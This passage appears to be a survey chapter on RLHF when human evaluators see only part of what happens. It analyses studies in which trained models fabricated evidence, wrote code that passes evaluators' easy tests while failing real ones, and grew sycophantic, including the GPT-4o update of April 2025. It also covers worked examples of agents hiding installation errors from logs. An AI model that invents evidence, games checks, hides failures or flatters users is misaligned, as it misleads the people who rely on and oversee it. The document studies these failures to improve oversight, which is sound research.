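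In this example, the outcomes *a*, *b* and *c* have rewards 0, 1 and 2. The evaluator can recognise *a* but cannot tell *b* from *c*. Actions *a* and *b* always lead to the outcomes of the same names. Action *c* leads to *c* 90% of the time and to *a* otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the highest of the three.

The evaluator sees only two distinct observations, so their feedback reduces to a single number, how often they prefer the ambiguous observation to *a*. They may choose that number for any reason, including to train the agent well.

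- If it is above one half, training selects *b*, which always produces the ambiguous sight. This is worth 1 and has a regret of 0.8.
- If it is below one half, training selects *a*, which is worth 0 and has a regret of 1.8.
- If it is exactly one half, all three actions look equally good, and training has no reason to prefer the best one.

Making the best action more reliable can increase the regret. If *c* slips once in a hundred times, it is worth 1.98, but training still selects *b* because *b* never slips. The regret rises from 0.8 to 0.98. If *c* never slipped, the two actions would tie and the agent could choose either.

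The evaluator may understand the situation perfectly and know that action *c* is best, but they cannot express this by comparing two observations, because any credit they give *c* also goes to *b*. Knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs sometimes lets a learning system recover such differences from the comparisons, but not in this example.

### Distorted rewards and probabilities

The evaluators considered so far would rate an outcome correctly if they knew what it was. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead studies people who misjudge how good outcomes are and how likely they are. Its model comes from cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices. A function $u$ distorts rewards, for instance by making a loss feel larger than an equal gain, and a function $w$ distorts probabilities. Both functions preserve order, so a better reward never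 seems worse and a more likely event never seems less likely. Three theorems describe when these distortions change the best policy.

Theorem 1 concerns a single decision, where the distorted view leads to the same policy as the true one because the action with the highest reward $R$ also has the highest distorted reward $u(R)$. (Strictly, $u$ must also give different rewards different values.) The proof compares actions with fixed rewards, and the result does not extend to actions with uncertain rewards. In the simplest installation case, the agent can only stop or attempt CUDA openly, with even odds of success. An evaluator who counts losses at three times their size rates success at 11, stopping at 1 and failure at −12 instead of −4. This ranks the three outcomes correctly, but it lowers the expected value of an attempt from 3.5 to −0.5. Training therefore selects stopping, which gives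 up 2.5 in true expected return. The same happens whenever the evaluator counts losses at more than 2.25 times their size.

Theorem 2 allows any number of steps but only two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best policy again survives the distortion. Write $P(s_1 \mid a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads to $s_1$, and $V$ for the value of continuing from a state. The difference in value between actions $a$ and $a'$ is

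$$\big(P(s_1 \mid a) - P(s_1 \mid a')\big)\,\big(V(s_1) - V(s_2)\big).$$

With only two states, the agent should pick the action most likely to lead to the better one. Distorting the probabilities does not change which action that is. The proof works backwards from the last step to show that the person recognises the better state at every step.

This formula leaves out immediate rewards because the proof assumes they are all zero until the last step. The theorem can fail without that assumption. Suppose an action gives up a reward of 2 now for a 10% chance of reaching a state worth 8 more. That chance is worth 0.8, so the action is a mistake, but someone who believes the probability is 30% will value the chance at 2.4 and take the action.

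Theorem 3 shows that three states and two steps are enough for the best policy to change, even if the person judges every reward correctly. Lee and colleagues use insurance as an example earlier in the paper. A person can pay a premium of 15 or accept a 1% risk of losing 1,000. The risk costs 10 on average, so declining is better, but anyone who thinks the risk is above 1.5% will prefer to pay. If the premium were 5, paying would be better, but anyone who thought the risk was below 0.5% would decline. With three possible outcomes, the person has to weigh a certain small loss against a small chance of a large one, which requires knowing how large the probability is, not just which of two probabilities is larger. The proof shows that the only function $w$ that never changes such a choice is $w(p) = p$, which means no distortion.

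Lee and colleagues conclude that the difference between the perceived and true best policies grows with the number of states and the length of the task. The three theorems support a weaker claim, because they establish only where a difference becomes possible, not how large it is.

RLHF avoids part of this problem because the agent encounters outcomes at their real frequencies during training, so people comparing finished runs don't have to estimate how often each outcome occurs. But a distorted sense of probability can still affect their guesses about what they can't see, such as whether there was a failure that the log doesn't show.

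The extreme case is what Lee and colleagues call a black swan: a rare event that people believe to be impossible and whose harm they also underrate. Their Theorem 4 separates two errors in a person's estimate of a policy's value. The first comes from limited experience and disappears as the person observes longer runs. The second comes from misperception and remains however long they watch. Under certain conditions, it is at least proportional to

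$$\frac{\big((R_{\max} - R_{bs})\,\epsilon_{\min} - R_{bs}\,\epsilon_{bs}\big)\,(R_{\max} - R_{bs})\,C_{bs}}{R_{\max}^2}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, and people underrate any loss larger than $R_{bs}$ by more than $C_{bs}$. The probability of a black swan lies between $\epsilon_{\min}$ and $\epsilon_{bs}$. The expression can be positive only if $R_{bs}$ is less than half of $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only when people seriously underrate more than half of the range of possible losses.

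Regret depends on how the error in perceived value differs between policies, so a lasting error does not by itself imply a worse policy. Suppose a flood could destroy the user's computer, and the agent's actions do not affect the risk. Evaluators who think floods are impossible will overrate every policy by the same amount and still select the best one. But if evaluators think hidden installation failures are impossible, they will overrate only the policies that can produce such failures, and training will favour an agent that hides its errors.

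## Human approval and correctness measured, 2024 to 2026

Lang and colleagues used a program as the evaluator in their simulations, so they could not test whether training on approval misleads real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge the output of language models before and after RLHF. People approved of more of the output after RLHF, but hardly any more of it was correct. Critics later found that some of these models had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary training.

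### An experiment with human evaluators

Comparing approval with correctness requires tasks with known right answers, and Wen and colleagues chose two. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question and two possible answers, then picks one answer and argues for it. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem (34 on average).

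The starting models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters each, fine-tuned to imitate good answers. Wen and colleagues then trained them by reinforcement learning on three reward signals:

- **General question answering.** A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two language models.
- **Task-specific question answering.** A reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind as in the experiment.
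- **Programming.** There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had judged programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests of their own. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Real correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with them.

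For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which model had produced an answer, and never saw the same question twice. For each task, they judged both models' output on 250 questions.

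| | General reward | Task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions they failed cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

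If we treat correctness as constant, these figures imply that the share of all answers that evaluators wrongly approved rose by about 8 points with the general reward, 11 with the task-specific reward and 14 for programming. Each rise is half the sum of the increases in approval and in wrong verdicts. This share is the overestimation error of the 2024 theory. Since approval rose too, all three trained models meet the definition of deceptive inflation relative to their starting models.

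Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones did not produce the effect. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, although with only ten programmers the last result is barely statistically significant. Evaluators did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes per question for both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

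### How wrong answers won approval

Both question-answering models invented evidence for wrong answers. The starting model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. For a question about the funding of open-access journals, it made up a quotation full of statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

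In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They contained fewer lines that would obviously crash on unusual input, which evaluators tended to look for first. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on simple tests, which the reward had trained the model to pass.

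Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model trained to sabotage programs when given a trigger. Their probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. One possible reason is that the model had learned a style of programming that passes easy tests, and had no hidden plan to detect.

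As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness itself and repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards, so reinforcement learning by itself did not cause the larger rise. In question answering, however, the control made the reward accurate but also made it ignore the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure. The programming control is easier to interpret because both rewards depended only on tests. Evaluators in that control became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

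### Could the models have answered correctly?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment, originally to build on it. Each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, apparently because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as insufficient. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

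A model in this position can do little better than guess, and the reward model's scores do not distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones, so training can only improve how convincing the model's arguments sound.

Chandna and colleagues retrained the question-answering model with the general reward after making three main changes. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

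They then cut the passages again but kept the other changes, and accuracy stayed near chance. This supports their claim that the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but not their further claim that it explains all of the *reward hacking*, which they define as a rising reward score with falling accuracy. Accuracy did not fall in this run even with the passages cut, so the newer model or the added reasoning must account for some of the difference. A reward score that rises while accuracy stays near chance is still close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

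The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific setting or the programming training. They found that the code for the programming experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result.

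In a reply included in that version, the original team argues that cutting long inputs is common in training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice and presents the training as standard.

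Nobody has challenged the human verdicts, so the experiment still shows that people with a few minutes per answer can judge a model less accurately after it has been trained with RLHF. The dispute is about how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The question-answering result shows what can happen when neither the model nor the reward can take account of the truth, a situation a competent developer would try to avoid. The programming result is better evidence about ordinary training, though its reward came from two easy tests rather than people.

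The percentages are a poor guide to current models. They come from small models that often failed the tasks, and the rerun suggests that a model able to find the right answer may learn to give it. A model that solves nearly all the problems gives people few wrong answers to approve. The risk would then shift to tasks at the limit of the model's ability, which are also harder for people to check in ten minutes. Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics tested that case.

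### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Evaluators can also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how training turns this preference into sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They argue that human comparisons give agreement a higher learned reward, and that optimisation then makes agreement more frequent.

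The second stage follows from the usual training objective, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Let $r(y)$ be the learned reward of response $y$, and let $k$ be the strength of optimisation, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi_k(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{k r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{k r}\big],$$

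where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over the starting model's responses. Training therefore reweights the responses that the starting model already gives. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of $A$ after training is $\mathbb{E}_0[A e^{kr}]/Z$. Subtracting the average before training gives

$$\mathbb{E}_k[A] - \mathbb{E}_0[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[A e^{kr}] - \mathbb{E}_0[A]\,\mathbb{E}_0[e^{kr}]}{Z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_0(A, e^{kr})}{Z}.$$

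The covariance is positive when agreeing responses have a higher average weight $e^{kr}$ than correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common in exactly that case.

In the first stage, only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can create a gap between the two groups. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average reward gap equals the average of $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ over these comparisons, where $P$ is the probability that people prefer the agreeing response.

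Optimisation can amplify a slight preference. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. People who compare the two responses prefer agreement 55% of the time. The learned reward is then higher for agreement by log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, so each unit of optimisation strength multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9.

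| Optimisation strength $k$ | Chance that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 23.4% |
| 5 | 40.5% |
| 10 | 65.0% |
| 20 | 93.3% |

The learned reward is the same in every row and represents people's choices perfectly. As optimisation gets stronger, the policy's chance of agreeing approaches 100%, even though people preferred agreement in only 55% of their choices.

With more than two responses, the average gap predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. The average gap is then about −0.09, in favour of correction, and very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly less common. But at $k = 1$ agreement rises from 20% to about 25%, because the model can drop the bad agreeing response and use the others more. Checking only the average reward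 of agreement could therefore miss this increase.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might favour agreement. An agreeable answer can feel more supportive even to someone who knows it is false, or the person judging may share the user's mistake. Only the second reason clearly fits the theory of perceived return, in which people's values are right but their beliefs about the world are wrong. In the first, people choose the agreeable answer because they like the support, which may conflict with what they would want on reflection. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person is the most likely to hold the mistaken belief.

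To measure how often reward models favor responses that endorse a user's mistake, researchers took factual questions and added a user's false suggestion or challenge. They generated 64 responses to each prompt that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

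They then drew several responses per prompt from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the average score had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. This result confirms the second stage of the argument, including the prediction that the same process can reduce sycophancy when the reward favours correction. The experiments did not test the first stage, because they measured finished reward models and not the human comparisons used to train them.

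### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that deployed systems trained on approval from users, rather than paid annotators, have already misled people. The best-known case of user feedback contributing to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version.

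OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes combined in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

OpenAI does not attribute the whole failure to these ratings. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and that this likely amplified the shift. It also says that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The account gives no measurements and does not compare models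 trained with and without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

The case fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture because people who press the thumbs-up button are judging replies to their own messages. But it cannot be used to test the conjecture, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

The evidence about why OpenAI released the update is clearer. Before launch, the company gave the model to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The same kind of user judgement had helped to train the model, so if users overrate agreeable answers when they press a feedback button, a trial that measures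 how much they like the model will also overstate its quality.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

### Correcting one bias can enlarge another

Shapira and colleagues propose a way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. For prompts that contain a false belief, developers would subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{kr}$ over the starting model's agreeing responses and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones. The penalty is

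$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the two-response case the penalty is log(11/9), about 0.2, which cancels the learned gap. The model then agrees 20% of the time no matter how strong the optimisation is. Among policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. The penalty doesn't change the ranking within agreeing responses or within correcting ones, so the rest of the reward still affects the policy.

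The correction does not remove sycophancy already present in the starting model. Developers would also need to know which prompts contain false beliefs, because penalising all agreement would discourage the model from confirming true ones. They would need a reliable detector of agreement too, and training might produce responses that endorse a belief in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction is optimal but do not test it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty.

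A penalty that reduces the behaviour it targets may still worsen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show this with response length, which reward models often overvalue. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using a public reward model and a penalty for each token. They did four training runs at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

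| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. The penalty caused these changes, since training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change with the penalty, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have judged the correction a success.

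Lamparth and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers highly, and once longer answers lose reward, removing a hedge both shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident. Some of the change may come directly from brevity, since a shorter answer has less room for doubts. The two explanations are hard to separate, but the model ends up overconfident either way.

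Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot establish whether the correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a correction that replaces one bias with another can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. This is because training reweights the starting model's responses, so the effect of a correction depends on the starting model. For example, if one model's short answers are careful and another's are blunt guesses, the same length penalty could make the first model concise and the second overconfident, even though the reward model and test set are the same for both.

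Developers can tell these outcomes apart by measuring the trained model itself, including its true performance and any change in other unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported all of this. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy together.

Length and sycophancy are linked too. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster averaged about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the training runs showed no significant change in it.

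## Inferring true return from a model of the evaluator's beliefs

Ordinary RLHF treats every judgement as a judgement of what really happened. If parents praise a clean floor when the dirt is under the couch, the system credits the praise to hiding dirt. With an accurate model of the parents' beliefs, it could credit most of the praise to throwing the dirt away, because that is probably what they thought they were praising.

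Lang and colleagues work out how much such a system could learn if it knew the evaluator's belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$ exactly. In some cases it can recover the true return up to the usual constant, but in others it still cannot determine the best policy.

### What known beliefs leave open

In the housework example, the parents think it 75% likely that a clean floor means the dirt is gone. Let $a$ be the return of throwing the dirt away and $b$ the return of sweeping it under the couch. If we fix the unknown constant by giving a half-cleaned floor its true return of 4, the parents' choices show that a clean floor has a perceived return of 7, so

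$$0.75a + 0.25b = 7.$$

The true returns, 10 and −2, satisfy this equation. But so do 6 and 10, which would mean that the parents prefer to have the dirt under the couch.

The *kernel* of $\mathbf{B}$, written $\ker \mathbf{B}$, is the set of changes to the returns that leave every perceived return the same. Adding 1 to $a$ and subtracting 3 from $b$ is one such change, because 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. If observations are deterministic and some trajectories look alike, there are more returns to find than observations, so such changes always exist.

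A learning system can rule some of them out if it knows that returns are sums of state rewards. Let $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ be the operation that turns a list of state rewards into a list of trajectory returns. Its *image*, $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, is the set of all return functions it can produce. Trajectories that pass through the same state share its reward, so changing the return of one may require changing the returns of others. In the housework example, each outcome can have its own state and its own reward, so this restriction rules out nothing.

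Theorem 5.2 combines the two conditions. A return function $\tilde{G}$ would produce exactly the same choices as the true return $G$ if and only if

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Lang and colleagues call the intersection the *ambiguity*, and call any $\tilde{G}$ of this form *feedback-compatible*.

The proof inverts the sigmoid, as before. If two return functions $G$ and $\tilde{G}$ lead to the same choice probabilities, they give the same differences in perceived return, so their perceived returns differ by a constant $c$. Each row of $\mathbf{B}$ sums to 1, so subtracting $c$ from every return in $\tilde{G}$ makes the perceived returns equal. The remaining difference between $\tilde{G}$ and $G$ then has a perceived return of zero everywhere, so it is in the kernel. It is also in the image, because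 $G$, $\tilde{G}$ and the constant can all be written as sums of state rewards. Conversely, adding an element of the kernel changes no perceived return and therefore no choice probability.

Unlike potential shaping, which only moves reward between steps, the ambiguity can change which policy is best.

### Why Example A stays ambiguous

In Example A, where an agent installing CUDA can keep error messages out of the log, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the command would have hidden an error. Suppose the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely. Adding 10 to the return of hidden success and subtracting 10 from that of open success then leaves the perceived return of a success message at 11, so the evaluator's choices stay the same. With even odds of success and a hiding penalty of 1, however, the change lowers the value of open installation from 3.5 to −1.5 and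 raises that of hidden installation from 3 to 8. Shifting just over 0.5 from the return of open success to that of hidden success is enough to make hiding look best.

Lang and colleagues use this kind of exchange to show that the ambiguity is dangerous. The same algebra also allows an exchange between the two trajectories that leave a silent log after the drivers are installed. All the return functions in this table fit the feedback of an evaluator with a suspicion of 0.5.

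| Return function | Open success | Hidden success | Stopping | Hidden failure | Best policy under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 11 | 11 | 1 | −5 | Install openly |
| Alternative 1 | 1 | 21 | 1 | −5 | Install and hide any error |
| Alternative 2 | 11 | 11 | −1 | −3 | Install and hide any error |
| Alternative 3 | 11 | 11 | 4 | −8 | Stop after the drivers |

In every row, success messages have an average return of 11 and silent logs have an average return of −2. An open failure always has a return of −4 because the evaluator recognises it. Even a system with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs cannot determine whether the user wants it to install openly, hide its errors or stop.

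The system could rule out the first alternative, but not the other two, if it also assumed that a working CUDA installation is worth the same to the user whichever command produced it.

### Why the ambiguity vanishes in Example B

In Example B, where an agent may install NumPy after Python, the evaluator is unsure only whether a silent log after Python means that the agent stopped or that it installed NumPy quietly. The evaluator recognises every other trajectory, and three of those determine the return of stopping:

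$$G(\text{stop after Python}) = G(\text{Python, then NumPy fails}) - G(\text{NumPy fails without Python}) + G(\text{do nothing}).$$

This works because both sides of the equation add up the same state rewards. Subtracting the second failure's return from the first's leaves the contribution of Python, and adding the return of doing nothing gives the remaining state rewards.

A system that knows the evaluator's beliefs can then infer the return of quiet success from their feedback. Measured relative to stopping, a silent log has a perceived return of 4.5 for an evaluator with an optimism of 0.9 and 0.5 for an evaluator with an optimism of 0.1. Dividing each perceived return by the evaluator's optimism gives the correct return of 5 in both cases, whereas ordinary RLHF trains a different agent for each evaluator.

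The same equation holds in Example A, but it doesn't help there. An agent that does nothing leaves an empty log, and so does one that skips the drivers and hides the resulting failure. The evaluator can't tell from an empty log that the agent did nothing, so the system lacks one of the three returns it needs.

Example B depends on trajectories that share states. Many language models are trained with a single score for each whole response, and if those scores can take any values, $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains every return function. The ambiguity is then the entire kernel, and the system needs another assumption about how the values of different responses are related.

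Random misreadings are easier to correct for than outcomes that always look the same. Suppose an evaluator misreads a log 20% of the time and considers success and failure equally likely beforehand. The evaluator then gives success a probability of 80% after reading "success" and 20% after reading "failure". The difference in perceived return between the two readings is 0.6 times the true difference, so a system given the error rate can divide by 0.6. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an evaluator who updates by Bayes' rule and gives every trajectory a nonzero prior probability. It holds even without data on what the evaluator saw each time.

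The noise must be mathematically reversible, which requires more than each outcome producing a different mixture of observations. If one outcome's mixture is exactly the average of the mixtures from two others, raising the returns of those two and lowering the return of the first can leave the feedback unchanged.

### Training with known beliefs

To use known beliefs in training, one changes how the reward model predicts choices. Instead of comparing the returns of two trajectories directly, it averages returns over what the evaluator would believe after each sequence of observations:

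$$\hat{P}(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,((\mathbf{B} \cdot \hat{G})(\vec{o}) - (\mathbf{B} \cdot \hat{G})(\vec{o}\,'))\big).$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the model's current estimate of the return. The cross-entropy loss stays the same. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the return functions that minimise this loss are exactly the feedback-compatible ones.

They tested this belief-aware training on the four simulated cases from their installation examples, with the same program supplying the feedback.

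| Case | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware training | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, even odds, suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
| A, one-in-ten odds, suspicion 0.9 | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| B, optimism 0.9 | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| B, optimism 0.1 | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The theory guarantees the two successes in Example B but not the one in Example A, where ambiguity remains. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. All ten runs in that case gave the same policy, so the luck was presumably in which compatible return function the fitting procedure tended to reach.

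Some compatible return functions lead to policies even worse than the one that maximises perceived value, as Lang and colleagues show in their Example C.29. The third alternative for Example A is another case, because it leads the agent to stop (true value 1), whereas ordinary RLHF would select hidden installation (true value 3). Knowing the evaluator's beliefs therefore does not always lead to a better policy. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that favour safe return functions, or that act cautiously when several very different ones fit.

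An agent improved by belief-aware training may look worse to the evaluator. In all three cases where belief-aware training found the best policy, the evaluator rates that policy below the one that ordinary RLHF selects. Developers who relied on the same evaluators to test the new agent would conclude that belief-aware training had failed. They would need to check what the agent actually did to see the improvement.

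### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors in $\mathbf{B}$ cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. Suppose the system uses $\mathbf{B} + \mathbf{\Delta}$ instead of $\mathbf{B}$, where the size of the error, $\|\mathbf{\Delta}\|$, is at most a sufficiently small number $\rho$. If it then picks the return function whose predictions come closest to the real perceived returns,

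$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\,XY(12XY^2 + 1).$$

$Y$ is the largest factor by which $\mathbf{B}$ can scale a return function in $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$. $X$ is large when $\mathbf{B}$ shrinks some difference between returns almost to zero, so that the system has to amplify what remains to recover it. Formally, if $r(\mathbf{B})$ is $\mathbf{B}$ restricted to $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, then $Y = \|r(\mathbf{B})\|$ and $X = \|(r(\mathbf{B})^T r(\mathbf{B}))^{-1}\|$. The error in any policy's value is no larger than the error in the return function, so the regret is at most twice the bound.

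Example B shows how much the size of the signal matters. If the evaluator's true optimism is $p_D$ but the system assumes $\hat{p}$, it infers that a quiet success is worth $5p_D/\hat{p}$ instead of 5. With even odds of success and an output penalty of 1, the agent still chooses quiet installation as long as this inferred value is above 4.

- If the real optimism is 0.9, the system can assume any value from just above 0 up to 1 and still choose correctly. Even at 1, it infers a return of 4.5.
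- If the real optimism is 0.1 and the system assumes 0.2, it infers a return of 2.5 and selects verbose installation, the same mistake as ordinary RLHF. Any assumed value above 0.125 causes it.

The bound is also loose. For an evaluator who sees everything, $X = Y = 1$ and the multiplier is still 13, so with an error of 0.01 in the modeled beliefs, the bound guarantees only that the error in the inferred returns is at most 13% of $\|G\|$. That norm combines the returns of all possible trajectories and can be enormous in a realistic environment. The theorem shows that belief-aware training can tolerate small errors in the modeled beliefs, but it gives developers little idea of how accurate the model needs to be.

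*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also finds that errors in beliefs carry over into the learned reward, in addition to statistical error from limited data. However, these beliefs are the learning system's own estimates of a hidden state, so the paper does not test whether one can correct for a human evaluator's mistakes.

### Beliefs about features instead of histories

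A belief matrix needs a column for every possible course of events. With 10 states and 20 steps, there can be up to $10^{20}$ of these, and no evaluator has beliefs about all of them. Lang and colleagues suggested instead modelling people's expectations about the features of a situation that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea.

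In this framework, a trajectory has features, and the evaluator's values are represented as a weight on each feature. The true return comes from applying these weights to the features the trajectory really has, and the perceived return comes from applying them to the features the evaluator believes it has. A *human belief model* specifies the real features, the believed features and the range of weights the evaluator might have.

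In a small example with invented numbers, an evaluator judging programs cares about whether they work on common inputs (worth 4) and whether they work on rare ones (worth 10). The evaluator can check the common inputs but guesses about the rare ones from how tidy the code is.

| Program | Works on common, rare inputs | Evaluator's belief | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
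| Tidy, fails on rare inputs | 1, 0 | 1, 0.9 | 4 | 13 |
| Messy, works on everything | 1, 1 | 1, 0.4 | 14 | 8 |

Ordinary RLHF learns to write tidy programs that fail. A system that knows the evaluator's beliefs can solve for the two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$w_1 + 0.9w_2 = 13, \qquad w_1 + 0.4w_2 = 8.$$

Subtracting gives $0.5w_2 = 5$, so $w_2 = 10$ and $w_1 = 4$. The system applies these weights to the real features and ranks the messy program higher, even though the evaluator consistently preferred the tidy one.

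The evaluator was wrong about both programs, but the system could still infer their values from their feedback because their beliefs about the rare inputs differed between the two. If they had given both programs a 0.9 chance, the system would have had only the first equation and could not have distinguished weights of 4 and 10 from weights of 13 and 0.

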